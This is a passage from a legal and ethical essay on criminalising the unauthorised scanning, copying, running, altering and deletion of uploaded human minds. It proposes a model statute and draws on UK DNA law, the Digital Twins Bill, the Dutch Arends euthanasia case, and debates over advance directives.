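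A reviewer for the *Human Rights Law Review* (*Book review*, 2007) found the constitutional argument original but thought problems in its detail raised "serious questions about its practical applicability". Annas and colleagues had started from a similar concern for the children but reached the opposite conclusion. They feared that people with predetermined genes might be deprived of their human rights, and thought this a reason not to create them. They also reported that virtually every scientist with an opinion considered a cloned pregnancy unsafe. The safety argument is the better of the two, although it would no longer apply if the technique became safe. Macintosh points out that a cloned child would be a human being with the same rights as anyone else, so the fear about rights is weak for clones, but it is much stronger for uploads, which would start with no rights.

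One could also reply to Macintosh that a law can punish the act that brought someone into existence without condemning the person. Rape is a crime, and this implies nothing about the worth of a child conceived by it. Macintosh could answer that rape laws protect the mother, whereas a cloning ban is aimed at the child's existence. That answer seems right, so the objection would apply to a flat ban on copies modelled on the protocol. It would mostly not apply to a law based on consent, because that law's purpose would be to protect Ana from the theft of her scan, and other instances of Ana could exist lawfully.

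An unlawful copy would nevertheless be in more danger than a clone, because courts routinely order the destruction of pirated software, while nobody proposes killing a child because its parents broke the law. The equal protection argument would not help an instance either, since the guarantee covers only persons. A statute on copying should therefore give an instance the same protection from harm whether or not the copying was authorized, though this would not settle what a court should do with the instance.

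### Have the bans worked?

No one has verifiably cloned a human being, but the bans explain little of this. There have been no confirmed births in places without a ban either, and the United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The technique is also unreliable. When researchers in Shanghai produced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep in 2017, they transferred 79 embryos to surrogates and got two live births. Few people want a clone enough to accept those odds. The main French cloning crime has no known prosecutions, so nobody knows how well its long limitation period or its application abroad would work.

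The number of bans does not show that they were needed. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who praised Macintosh's book, asked how cloning had become "one of the most widely outlawed activities on the planet". BioEdge's *Cloning Ban Unconstitutional, Says California Academic* reports that he attributed the bans to abortion politics, because opponents of abortion saw a ban as a way to win legal rights for embryos. This fits the dispute at the United Nations but cannot be the whole explanation, since Belgium and its allies wanted to ban reproductive cloning while letting states permit research on cloned embryos. If Caplan is even partly right, uploads may wait longer for a law, because no comparable movement has a reason to campaign for them.

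Gene editing is a better test than cloning because it is easier. The scientist He Jiankui implanted edited human embryos even though Chinese guidelines already forbade it, and three children were born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. The rules had not stopped him once the technique was within reach. The authorities learned of the births largely because he had been preparing to publicise them, whereas the employee who ran Ana's instances would have had every reason to keep quiet.

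## Defining the crimes of scanning, copying and running a mind, with two British models

If the legality of copying a mind depends on what the original allowed, the law has to specify which acts need permission and who may give it. The United Kingdom already has a consent-based offence for DNA, and a bill that an MP introduced in September 2026 would require consent for digital models of people. Neither would protect Ana as it stands, but a drafter could borrow the DNA offence's structure and avoid the bill's mistakes.

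### Analysing someone's DNA without consent

Section 45 of the *Human Tissue Act 2004* makes it a crime to hold material from a human body that includes cells, intending its DNA to be analysed without "qualifying consent" and the results to be used for something other than an excepted purpose. The *Human Tissue Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* list medical treatment and criminal justice among the excepted purposes and state that the offence applies throughout the UK. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine, or both.

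The crime is complete before anyone analyses the DNA. A man who keeps a rival's coffee cup to have the saliva tested has already committed it, so the police need not wait for the laboratory's result. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, calls this DNA "theft", although the rival has lost only a used cup. The same timing would suit scans, because if the police had to wait until someone started an instance, there would already be a victim.

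Section 45 would not apply to the employee who took Ana's scan, because the scan contains no cells. A file of someone's DNA sequence contains none either, so the section no longer applies once a laboratory has turned the sample into data and discarded it. The section comes closest to covering uploading at an earlier stage, when someone holds a preserved brain and intends to scan it. The brain is bodily material, but mapping its connections is not DNA analysis. Parliament could close that gap by adding a few words to the section.

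The rules on consent after death in Schedule 4 of the *Human Tissue Act 2004* only partly suit uploads. A dead person's decision about DNA testing is binding if it was still in force at death. If there was no such decision, anyone in a "qualifying relationship" to the dead person, including close relatives and longstanding friends, may consent. According to the explanatory notes, the Act's usual ranking of relatives does not apply here, so a brother could agree to a test that the widow opposed. This is tolerable for DNA, since a relative may need the result for their own health, but for a scan it would let one estranged brother bring Ana back as software. A law on scans should make her directive binding after death, as Schedule 4 would, and let nobody else consent if she left none.

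One exemption covers material from people who died at least 100 years ago, but only if they died before the section came into force on 1 September 2006. For anyone who has died since, the protection never expires. The same rule should apply to scans, because an instance started in 200 years would be as conscious as one started tomorrow. Another exemption covers samples that were already in storage in 2006, if the holder cannot identify the donor and is unlikely to be able to. No scan could qualify for a similar exemption, because anyone could identify the person by running the scan and asking their name.

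Under the Act, consent to use tissue for a purpose such as research also covers any DNA analysis the research involves. A law on scans should not extend consent in this way. Someone who leaves their brain to a research bank has not agreed to be run as software, even if doing so would be valuable research.

### The Digital Twins Bill

In August 2026 Chi Onwurah MP, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, announced a bill against "stealth-twinning". Technology platforms build models of their users from purchases, friends and viewing habits, then use the models to predict behaviour and target advertising. The bill would ban creating such "digital twins" without the person's express permission.

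In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah provisionally defines a digital twin as "a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual". It must be created to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance" and have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences.

An instance of Ana meets all three parts, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that it was conscious or a legal person. It qualifies because of the words "cognitive performance", since most laws on digital replicas cover only a person's face and voice. The stored scan is a less certain case because it records Ana's personality and values but cannot speak or interact with anyone until someone runs it.

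The definition is also very broad. According to Onwurah's announcement, it would cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. A supermarket's prediction of what a customer will buy would then fall in the same category as a running mind, and no single penalty could suit both. The word "creation" is also a problem, because Ana agreed to the creation of her scan. The employee could argue that the twin already existed and that running it was use, not creation. A court might instead treat each of the thousand instances as a new twin, but a criminal statute should not leave that open.

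For consent, Onwurah would adopt the standard in UK data protection law, which requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The word "specific" would help Ana, because agreeing to a backup is not agreeing to be run. But the same body of law lets people withdraw consent at any time, after which a company may have to erase their data. That rule is reasonable for a marketing profile, but applied to a running instance, it would let the original end someone else's life by withdrawing consent.

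The proposal mentions possible exemptions for educational research and for "deceased individuals". Exempting the dead would be disastrous for uploads, although it would make sense for a museum that wants a talking replica of Churchill. Scanning destroys the brain, so the first people to be uploaded will probably all be dead. Ana's directive allows an instance only after she dies, when the exemption would remove her protection. The research exemption would be almost as bad, since laboratories are likely to run the first uploads.

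The official wording of the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) is milder than its publicity. The long title refers to "the regulation of software or algorithms" that model a person's preferences or behaviours, and to individuals' rights over their data, but does not mention a ban. Onwurah's later newsletter, *Bringing Back Hope!*, describes the bill more narrowly still, as requiring consent to the use of a person's likeness.

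None of these versions is likely to become law soon. Onwurah introduced the bill on 9 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP ten minutes to argue for a proposal. Parallel Parliament's *Access to Finance for Women in Business* (2025), which covers another Ten Minute Rule bill, explains that such bills have little chance of going further without the government's support or unanimous consent. Howse's *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (2026) makes the same prediction about Onwurah's bill. Parliament set the second reading for 13 November, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) does not list the bill for that day, and Parliament did not list it for 4 December either.

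William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggested a simpler rule in 2025, a ban on simulating living people without their consent. It would be easy to explain to voters, because any of them could be simulated. It also concerns what someone does with a model, so Ana's consent to the scan would not protect the employee. But the word "living" leaves out the dead, as Onwurah's exemption would, and "simulating" is too broad, since it includes a political scientist having a language model predict how a named senator will vote. The rule would work better if it covered only emulations made from a person's brain.

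### What replica, hacking and theft laws leave out

Replica laws protect how a person looks and sounds. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is typical, and it would not help Ana with the hour on the private server. Denmark's amended copyright law, as Onwurah describes it, gives people rights over their face, voice and body, requires platforms to remove fakes quickly, and lets victims seek compensation. The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in 2025, would create a federal right against realistic replicas of someone's voice or visual likeness. All three would cover a convincing video of Ana with no mind behind it, but not an instance that communicates only in text or one that an operator never shows to anybody.

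Onwurah also notes that people can freely assign and license their rights under the ELVIS Act. This suits singers, who earn money by licensing their voices. A right to run someone's mind should not be transferable in the same way, or the permission Ana gave one company could pass to a buyer she had never heard of.

Computer misuse law covers the taking of the file much better than what happened to it afterwards. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access. *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (Wilson, 2019) explains that whether access is unauthorised depends on the consent of the computer's owner. The employee could not rely on having a password, because in the Allison case of 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express worker who was allowed to open some customers' accounts had no authority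 to open others. A British court could therefore probably convict someone who did what the employee did, although the maximum sentence under section 1 is only two years.

The private server is different because the employee owned it and so authorised everything that happened on it. Likewise, the company could have run a thousand instances on its own machines, in open breach of Ana's directive, without any unauthorised access. When a computer contains someone else's mind, authorisation should not be left to the computer's owner.

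Wilson mainly criticises section 1 for covering too much. Companies define authorisation through terms of service and internal policies, so a breach that would otherwise be a civil matter can become a crime merely because it involves a computer. A law on uploads would have the same fault if it punished every breach of a hosting contract. It should punish people for exceeding what the original allowed, and leave the company's other terms to contract law.

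The law of theft adds very little protection. In *Oxford v Moss*, in the late 1970s, a student took an exam paper, meaning to read it and put it back. An English court held that he had not stolen the information on it, because confidential information is not property that can be stolen. Taking a disk that held an uploaded mind would be theft of the disk, and the court would have no reason to consider whose mind was on it.

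### Defining "copying" and "running"

A ban on all copying would cover backups and transfers. It would also cover ordinary use, because a computer copies a program into working memory to run it. In the copyright case *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), an American appeals court held that a repair company had copied a customer's software just by switching on the computer, which loaded the program into memory. Congress created an exception for repairs five years later.

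A ban on all copying would also miss some of the worst conduct. The employee could have stolen the only disk, or run the scan on the company's own servers at night, without making a copy.

The offence should be putting a scan under the control of anyone, including the offender, whom the original has not allowed to hold it. The company could then make as many backups as it needed, but the employee would commit the crime as soon as the file reached the private server or the disk left the building. The definition also has to cover parts of a scan. Otherwise the employee could escape the offence by sending half the file to each of two accomplices.

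Running is easier to define, because it is a particular kind of computation. Running a scan means computing what the emulated brain does next, then what it does after that, and so on. Checking the file for errors does not count as running, even though the computer reads every byte. Neither does playing back a recording of an earlier run, because the computer only looks up states already computed. Excluding playback is useful because investigators may need to study such recordings as evidence.

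There should be no minimum running time. An instance run at 100 times normal speed for one minute of clock time would go through an hour and forty minutes. It also shouldn't matter whether the operator watched, because someone who starts an instance and forgets about it may do more harm than someone who pays attention.

### Six offences

The table ranks six offences. The three-year maximum for possession comes from section 45, and the other figures only show relative gravity. Torture would remain a separate crime, graver than unauthorized running.

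| Act | Mental element | Whose consent counts | Main defence | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a scan | Intends a scan that someone could run, and is aware that consent may be missing | The original's | Reasonable belief in consent | 7 years |
| Possessing a scan | Knows what the file is and that consent is missing | The original's | Handing it over promptly | 3 years, or 7 with intent to run it |
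| Copying a scan into the wrong hands | Intends the transfer, and is aware that consent may be missing | The original's, and the instance's if the file is a saved state | Rescuing an instance | 7 years |
| Running a scan | Intends to run it, and is aware that consent may be missing | The same as for copying | Rescuing an instance | 14 years |
| Altering an instance | Intends to change what it remembers, feels or wants | The instance's | Emergency repair | 14 years |
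| Deleting a scan or an instance | Intends the loss | The original's for an unused scan, the instance's for an instance | A court order | 5 years for a scan, life for an instance |

**Taking a scan** hurts nobody by itself if the scanner is harmless, but it is worse than taking a DNA sample because the person scanned can never be sure afterwards that every copy is gone. The offence should include holding a preserved brain with intent to scan it without consent, just as section 45 covers holding bodily material with intent to analyse its DNA without consent. Onwurah's proposal would not let children under 13 consent to a digital twin. The minimum age for consenting to a scan should be 18, because the scan may outlast the person by centuries.

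**Possessing a scan** should be a crime even if the holder has no plan to run it. Section 45 has to require a plan because people pick up each other's hair and cells by accident, but nobody acquires a petabyte of another person's brain that way. However, a cloud provider may store an encrypted scan without knowing what it is, so the prosecutor should have to prove that the holder knew what it was. An employee who copies a scan to show the police that a host is abusing uploads also needs a defence, provided they hand it over promptly.

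**Copying a scan** raises the question of the instance's consent when the file is a saved state. If an instance of Ana has been running for a year, a snapshot of it contains a year that Ana never lived, including things the instance may not want her to know. Ana's consent alone should not be enough to give anyone the snapshot. The rescue defence would cover a technician who moves an instance off a failing machine to any available server. It should also cover a person who helps an instance copy itself away from someone tormenting it.

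**Running a scan** for the first time can depend only on the original's consent, because there is no instance to ask. The offence also protects the original's interest in deciding whether anyone else will have her memories and know her secrets. That interest remains even if an instance with a pleasant life has no complaint because it would not otherwise exist. The thief's instance would also be completely in the thief's power, however pleasantly its life began. Once an instance is running, the original's permission should no longer decide whether it continues, so Ana could forbid a second instance but could not order the deletion of the first.

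**Altering an instance** requires the instance's own consent, because it will live with the result. This consent is unusually easy to fake. An operator who wants to make an instance more obedient could ask permission, get a refusal, reset the instance and ask again in different words. After 500 attempts, one instance might agree, and it would honestly report that nobody had pressured it. An operator could also make the change first and ask for approval afterwards. The law should disregard consent obtained by either method and treat a reset as an alteration in its own right.

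**Deleting** an unused scan against the original's wishes destroys something she may have been counting on, but nobody experiences the loss while it happens. Deleting an instance is much closer to killing, though how close depends on what survives. If an operator deletes one of two instances that started a minute ago, the other still has nearly everything the deleted one had. If an instance has run for ten years and nobody saved its state, a decade of someone's life is lost. A judge could take this into account in sentencing, so the offence doesn't need to be split into degrees. Pausing an instance is not deletion, because someone can resume it, but a pause that the operator never intends to end should count as deletion.

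A prosecutor could often charge several of these offences for one course of conduct, and how many of them should count is a separate question.

### Partial, damaged and imitative copies

Few stolen scans will be as complete as Ana's. Suppose the employee had taken only the regions that store her memories, hoping to extract her passwords. Such a fragment might not be able to support consciousness, but taking it would still be a very serious invasion of privacy. The offences of taking, possessing and copying should therefore cover any brain data detailed enough to preserve a substantial part of someone's memories or character. A hospital MRI scan would fall well below that level.

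Running a fragment is a different problem because what matters is whether the fragment could feel anything. Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain are needed for feeling. British law has dealt with a similar disagreement by setting a limit that inspectors can check. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, although people still disagree about when an embryo begins to matter. Regulations could likewise let laboratories run isolated circuits, such as a retina, without a licence, but require full consent for running the cortex and thalamus together, which many neuroscientists think are central to consciousness.

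The limits have to be technical, because the obvious way to test whether a stolen file works is to run it, which would repeat the crime. A prosecutor should be able to rely on how much of the brain the file covers and at what resolution, and the defence should not be able to demand that the file be run.

Damage to a scan should not excuse running it either. If one synapse in ten is missing, the instance may be confused, unable to speak, or in pain that the original never had. A law that covered only faithful emulations would exclude the instances most likely to be suffering. A person who knows that a scan is damaged and runs it anyway has acted worse than one who believed it was sound. Covering damaged scans is particularly important because a torture offence might require the emulation to reproduce the brain functions involved in pain. A damaged instance might not meet that requirement,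 which would leave the running offence as the only serious charge.

Models that imitate someone, such as a chatbot trained on Ana's diary, belong under a different law. Ana may deserve compensation for such a chatbot, and Onwurah's bill would be a reasonable place to start, but nobody should face 14 years in prison for making one. A chatbot trained on thousands of hours of conversation with an unlawful instance is a harder case, but it is still an imitation. The crime was running the instance to get the conversations, and a court could consider the profits from the chatbot when sentencing whoever ran the instance.

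### A model text

A short statute along these lines might read:

> (1) A "scan" is data recorded from a person's brain in enough detail to preserve a substantial part of that person's memories or character. It includes a saved state of an instance. Regulations may set the coverage and resolution that meet this test.
>
> (2) To "run" a scan is to compute successive states of the brain it records, at any speed and for any length of time. Regulations may exempt parts of a brain that are too limited to support experience.
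>
> (3) A person commits an offence if they intentionally do any of the following while aware that the required consent is or may be missing: (a) make a scan, or hold a brain to make one; (b) put all or part of a scan under the control of anyone not entitled to hold it, including themselves; (c) run a scan; (d) change what an instance remembers, feels or wants, including by a reset; or (e) delete a scan or an instance.
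>
> (4) A person also commits an offence if they hold a scan, knowing that it is a scan and that the required consent is missing.
>
> (5) Changing or deleting an instance requires that instance's consent. Every other act requires the original's consent. If a scan contains an instance's own memories, that instance must also consent.
>
> (6) Consent must be explicit and specific to the act. The original's consent or refusal remains in force after death, and nobody else may supply it. An instance's agreement has no effect if anyone altered or reset the instance to obtain it.
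>
> (7) A defendant has a defence if they reasonably believed that there was consent, acted to save an instance from loss or serious harm, obeyed a court order, or held a scan only to hand it over promptly.

Under this text, scanning Ana was not a crime, because she agreed to it. The employee broke subsection (3)(b) when the file reached the private server, and subsection (4) for as long as it stayed there. All thousand instances were unlawful under (3)(c). This would be true even if Ana had died beforehand, because her directive gave permission to the company and not to its staff. If the company itself had run the scan after her death, only its first instance would have been lawful.

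The reset falls under (3)(d). A victim of torture might well want to forget it, but the employee did not ask. If the employee then shut down the other 999 instances, that was deletion under (3)(e). A court should judge the deletion by what each instance was before the reset, and reject the argument the defence would make, that little was lost because each instance had just become identical to the scan again. Otherwise anyone could make a deletion look trivial by resetting the instance first.

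The police could hold the surviving instance and copy it to a safe machine under the defences in subsection (7). But if they switched off the server in the usual way, they might erase whatever the instance had in working memory, including everything it had experienced since its last saved state. They would need to pause it and save its state before anyone cut the power.

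## A Dutch dementia case and directives over one's own copies

In April 2016 Marinou Arends, a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease. The woman no longer understood what euthanasia was, and she seemed to resist. Arends relied on a directive the woman had written years earlier. The case became the leading Dutch precedent on when an earlier self may bind a later one. Ana also tries to bind later selves when she signs a directive about her future instances.

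### Mrs Cornel's directive

*On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) calls the patient Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. After her own diagnosis in 2012, she asked in writing for euthanasia while she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she changed this to "when I deem the time is right". Her family doctor thought she was competent both times.

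In the nursing home Mrs Cornel cried, wandered the corridors at night looking for her husband, and told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel said this would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. The family, the treatment team and two independent doctors agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that she had met the conditions in her directive. Arends then put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. While Arends was injecting the next drug, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her relatives held her down or, on another account, gently laid her back. Arends took the movement for a reflex.

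Buijsen's *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* reports that five bodies ruled on the case and disagreed. The euthanasia review committee thought the two versions of the directive contradicted each other, and that Arends should have stopped when Mrs Cornel moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors charged her with unlawfully ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. The district court acquitted her of both in 2019. It held that a doctor need not ask for confirmation from someone who cannot understand the question, because requiring this would make directives useless.

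In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the doctor's acquittal. It held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation, and may interpret unclear wording using other evidence of the patient's intentions. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and her behaviour may show that her condition is not the one she described in the request. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, add that a patient who changes her mind while competent has withdrawn the directive. A patient who later seems content cannot have euthanasia, even if she once requested it in writing.

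Dutch law therefore lets a doctor act on the earlier self's directive only if the patient's present interests also support euthanasia, as *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) explains. Asscher and van de Vathorst would themselves follow a directive even for a patient who showed no sign of suffering. Few cases meet both conditions. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) reports that review committees received only nine cases in 2023. Of the 14 requests studied in detail, only two ended with a doctor performing euthanasia on someone who had entirely lost the capacity to decide. In another, the doctor saw a man who could still dance, while his wife described falls, incontinence and nights of anguished shouting.

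Buijsen objects that the Supreme Court relied on parliamentary papers about twenty years old and never mentioned fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's choice about how to die, but it also obliges states to protect vulnerable people from choices they do not fully understand. The court may have balanced the two correctly, but it did not explain how.

### Dworkin and Dresser

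The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the earlier self. His *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) considers two reasons for letting people make decisions that others think are bad for them. The first, that people usually know their own interests best, gives directives little support, because nobody is an expert on circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin preferred the second, that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives, including the last stage, around their own values. On this view, someone who has lost the capacity to do this cannot overrule what she decided when she had it.

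Dworkin's example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day, because his plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. If he begs after an accident has deranged him, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, because he is in no condition to change his mind. Dworkin admitted this view has "austere consequences". A patient with dementia who pleads for treatment she once refused has no right to it on grounds of autonomy, though others may find it inhumane to deny her.

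The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she also cites research showing that people overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. Many patients with dementia adapt, and forget the values that led them to write the directive. Doctors who obey it may then kill someone who is enjoying her life, for reasons that no longer matter to her.

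Wijsbek and Nys answer that Mrs Cornel had seen the disease up close and predicted her own future accurately. They also deny that severe dementia changes a person's values in the relevant sense. Following the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, they contrast a patient with dementia with Saul, who revoked his old values when he converted and became Paul. The patient has not revoked hers, because she can no longer assess them.

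Most of this dispute does not arise for an upload in working order. An instance of Ana could remember why she signed her directive, reason about it and explain why it now disagrees. It would be like the Jehovah's Witness who begs for a transfusion while competent, so even Dworkin's theory supports the instance. If the instance is a different person from Ana, her claim to bind it is weaker still. Dworkin conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if a person did not survive dementia, because the earlier self would then be controlling somebody else. The instance's objection should therefore prevail whether or not the instance is the same person as Ana.

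### Directives that override a later refusal

In psychiatry, a self-binding or "Ulysses" directive can be enforced over the writer's protests. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, can use one to consent in advance to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse when manic. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them, and told them to ignore his pleas. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike other psychiatric directives, these cannot be revoked in the circumstances for which they were written.

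The Netherlands has regulated these directives since 2008 and put them under a new mental health statute in 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, list the safeguards:

- Someone must assess the writer's capacity when the writer makes the directive.
- The directive must state when compulsory treatment should begin, what it should consist of and how long it may last.
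- It must also name a contact person and give the period for which it is valid.
- A second, independent psychiatrist must review the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment.

Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, cite a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder in which 69% wanted a self-binding clause, but very few Dutch patients have a self-binding directive. One patient they interviewed valued the directive because it let doctors act before the patient became dangerous, which the ordinary rules on compulsory care did not. But the earlier doctors intervene, the more likely the patient can still decide. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern about such directives. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*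 notes that doctors would usually enforce the contracts when the patient was most likely still legally competent.

A Ulysses directive is easiest to defend when the writer has temporarily lost capacity, will recover, and gains from the treatment. A healthy instance of Ana has lost no capacity. If a host deletes it on Ana's instructions, it will never recover and say whether she was right. If her instructions require it to work, someone else may collect its wages.

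A Ulysses directive over an upload has one good use. A faulty emulation might leave an instance delirious or in constant pain, and Ana could instruct the host to pause any such instance, even if it protested, until engineers could repair it. The Dutch safeguards would transfer well. An independent expert would confirm the fault, and a judge would authorise any long pause. Ending the instance would be much harder to justify than ending Mrs Cornel's life. Nobody could suspend her Alzheimer's until there was a cure, but a paused instance feels nothing and can wait for a repair, so a host could rarely show that the instance's suffering had no prospect of improvement.

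### Vetoes and self-binding instructions

A directive over copies may contain vetoes, which forbid others to make or run a copy, such as "Never run my scan" or Ana's limit of one instance. It may also contain self-binding instructions, which govern an instance once it exists. For example, Ana might write that her instance must work for her family's firm, never copy itself, or end after a year.

A veto is much easier to enforce. If the host obeys it, no instance exists to object, and the veto restricts only people who want to use the file. Medical law already gives refusals more force than requests. Wijsbek and Nys point out that treating people against their will always violates their autonomy, whereas declining to kill them on request does not. No country obliges doctors to perform euthanasia, but Gloeckler and colleagues found that refusals of non-psychiatric treatment are binding in Switzerland,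 Germany and the Netherlands, even if the patient may die as a result. Wrongly obeying a veto is also less serious than wrongly overriding one, because a scan left on the disk can be started later, while starting it creates somebody.

A veto on running a scan after death can be justified without settling whether the dead have rights, because living people also benefit from it. Nobody could safely agree to a medical backup if every veto lapsed at death. Menon (2020), in *Technological Immortality and Its Legal Issues*, explains that whether the dead have rights depends on whether rights protect choices, which the dead cannot make, or interests, some of which may survive death. Menon gives the example of a composer who wants unpublished music destroyed, although the family would lose the income.

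If the company starts an instance in breach of a veto, the veto does not authorise anyone to delete that instance. What a court should do with the instance is a separate question.

### Has an instance that remembers agreeing agreed?

A host that wanted to enforce a self-binding instruction would point out that the instance remembers signing it. People have to keep promises they made last year, and an upload is supposed to continue the life of the person who was scanned. If the instance claims Ana's memories and friendships as its own, it can hardly deny that her signature is its own too.

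But remembering a promise cannot by itself create a duty to keep it. Suppose Ana borrowed $10,000 the day before her scan. A thousand instances would each remember borrowing the money, but the lender could not collect $10 million. Memory is also poor evidence of consent when the host can edit it. A court should look for a record made before the scan and kept by someone other than the host.

Even a genuine signature may be weak evidence of what the signer was willing to undergo. If the scanner leaves the brain intact, Ana goes home afterwards, and she may have agreed to a year of unpaid work because she expected someone else to do it. Her consent would be more convincing if scanning destroyed the brain and she expected to wake up as the instance, but Dresser's point about poor forecasts would then apply especially strongly. The first people to be uploaded will have no one to ask what it is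 like, whereas people who fear dementia can visit a nursing home, as Mrs Cornel had.

Even if the instance really did agree, ordinary law limits what it could have agreed to. Competent adults may bind themselves to a job, but if they quit, American and English courts may award damages and will not force them to work. Nobody can give an employer an enforceable right to kill them. An instruction about work should therefore create, at most, an ordinary contract that the instance can leave. An instance that loses its server when it resigns has no real choice, so the host should have to keep it running or transfer it to another host.

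Ana has a better claim to stop an instance from starting further instances, because each would also have her private memories. This power is closer to a veto than to control over the instance's life. It should not stop the instance from keeping a backup of itself, which it may need to survive a hardware failure.

### Hanson's short-lived workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts, without recommending, an economy of self-binding copies. An upload starts a second instance of itself, called a "spur", to do a task. The spur works for perhaps a few hours, hands over the result, and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson expects most uploads to see a spur's end less as a death than as forgetting part of a day, as people do after drinking too much at a party. He also expects competition to favour minds that can accept this.

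The comparison with forgetting fits the upload that stays behind, which merely lacks the spur's memories, but not the spur itself, which never wakes up the next morning as the drinker does. A follower of Parfit could reply that nearly everything that matters about the spur survives in the upload it split from. Many spurs might end calmly because they held this view. But the view is much less plausible when a spur has run for three months than when it has run for two hours, and any time limit would have to be measured in subjective time.

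Hanson's point about competition also weakens the evidence of consent. If employers copy only the minds that accept their ending without protest, the spurs' agreement mainly reflects how employers chose them. This is partly true of firefighters too, since fire services choose people who are willing to take risks, and nobody thinks their consent is void. But firefighters, unlike spurs, can quit if they lose their nerve.

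A spur should have the same option. Before ending it, the employer should have to ask whether it still agrees, and keep it running if it refuses. This need not be expensive. Hanson assumes that an upload's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so retirement at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about a thousandth as much. The employer could set the money aside before starting the spur. A drawback is that the spur would live through one day for every two years and nine months outside, but it could later move to a faster machine if someone paid.

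The employer could still avoid a refusal by pausing the spur before it answers. This would resemble the sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee. The Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may sedate a patient with advanced dementia beforehand, because her behaviour may be irrational or unpredictable. But a working spur can understand the question, so an employer that pauses it to avoid hearing the answer should be treated as having been refused.

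### What people can already sign

The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left a deed that barred the use of his image for 25 years and passed the rights in his name and likeness to a charity. He could do this because California treats a dead celebrity's likeness as transferable property. No law gives Ana similar property in her scan. A 25-year limit would also be too short for a file that may last for centuries. But giving control to a charity is a useful idea, because heirs may be tempted to sell.

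Since 2016, French law has let people leave instructions about keeping, erasing and disclosing their personal data after death. They can change the instructions at any time and name someone to carry them out, and a company's terms of service cannot remove these rights. This is the strongest of the existing tools, but the law does not mention running a file. A company with permission to keep Ana's scan could argue that she left no instruction against starting it. An instruction to erase data could also be as dangerous to a running instance as the right to withdraw consent under UK data protection law.

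Legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey have proposed that people put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills to stop others from building chatbots of them after death. The clause only forbids, and it could easily be extended to scans. But a will mainly directs the people who handle the estate, so without a supporting statute the clause might not stop a company that already had the data.

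Cryonics organisations, which preserve people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, have had to plan much further ahead. Alcor, in Arizona, lets members record their preferences about revival, which could include accepting or refusing revival as software. These preferences can only guide whoever is in charge of the revival, because nobody knows what techniques will exist. Some members also set up trusts to hold money for their revival. A trust would suit uploads well, because a trustee with money and a legal duty can still go to court after every relative has died.

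### The terms a directive needs

Tirkey (2026) lists "future-oriented consent" among five principles for governing digital identity, including after death. That consent has to be specific to be usable. Ana's directive allows the company to run her scan only after her death and only as one instance, but it leaves much else unspecified.

| Term | What Ana wrote | What she should add |
|---|---|---|
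| Number | One instance | Whether this means one at a time or one ever, and what happens after a crash |
| Purpose | Nothing | Permitted uses, with a ban on sale, experiments and unpaid work |
| Speed | Nothing | Normal speed, unless the instance asks for another |
| Revocation | Nothing | Ana may withdraw permission until an instance starts; after that, the instance decides about its own life |
| Enforcement | Nothing | A trustee who can inspect the logs and sue, with a public official as a substitute |

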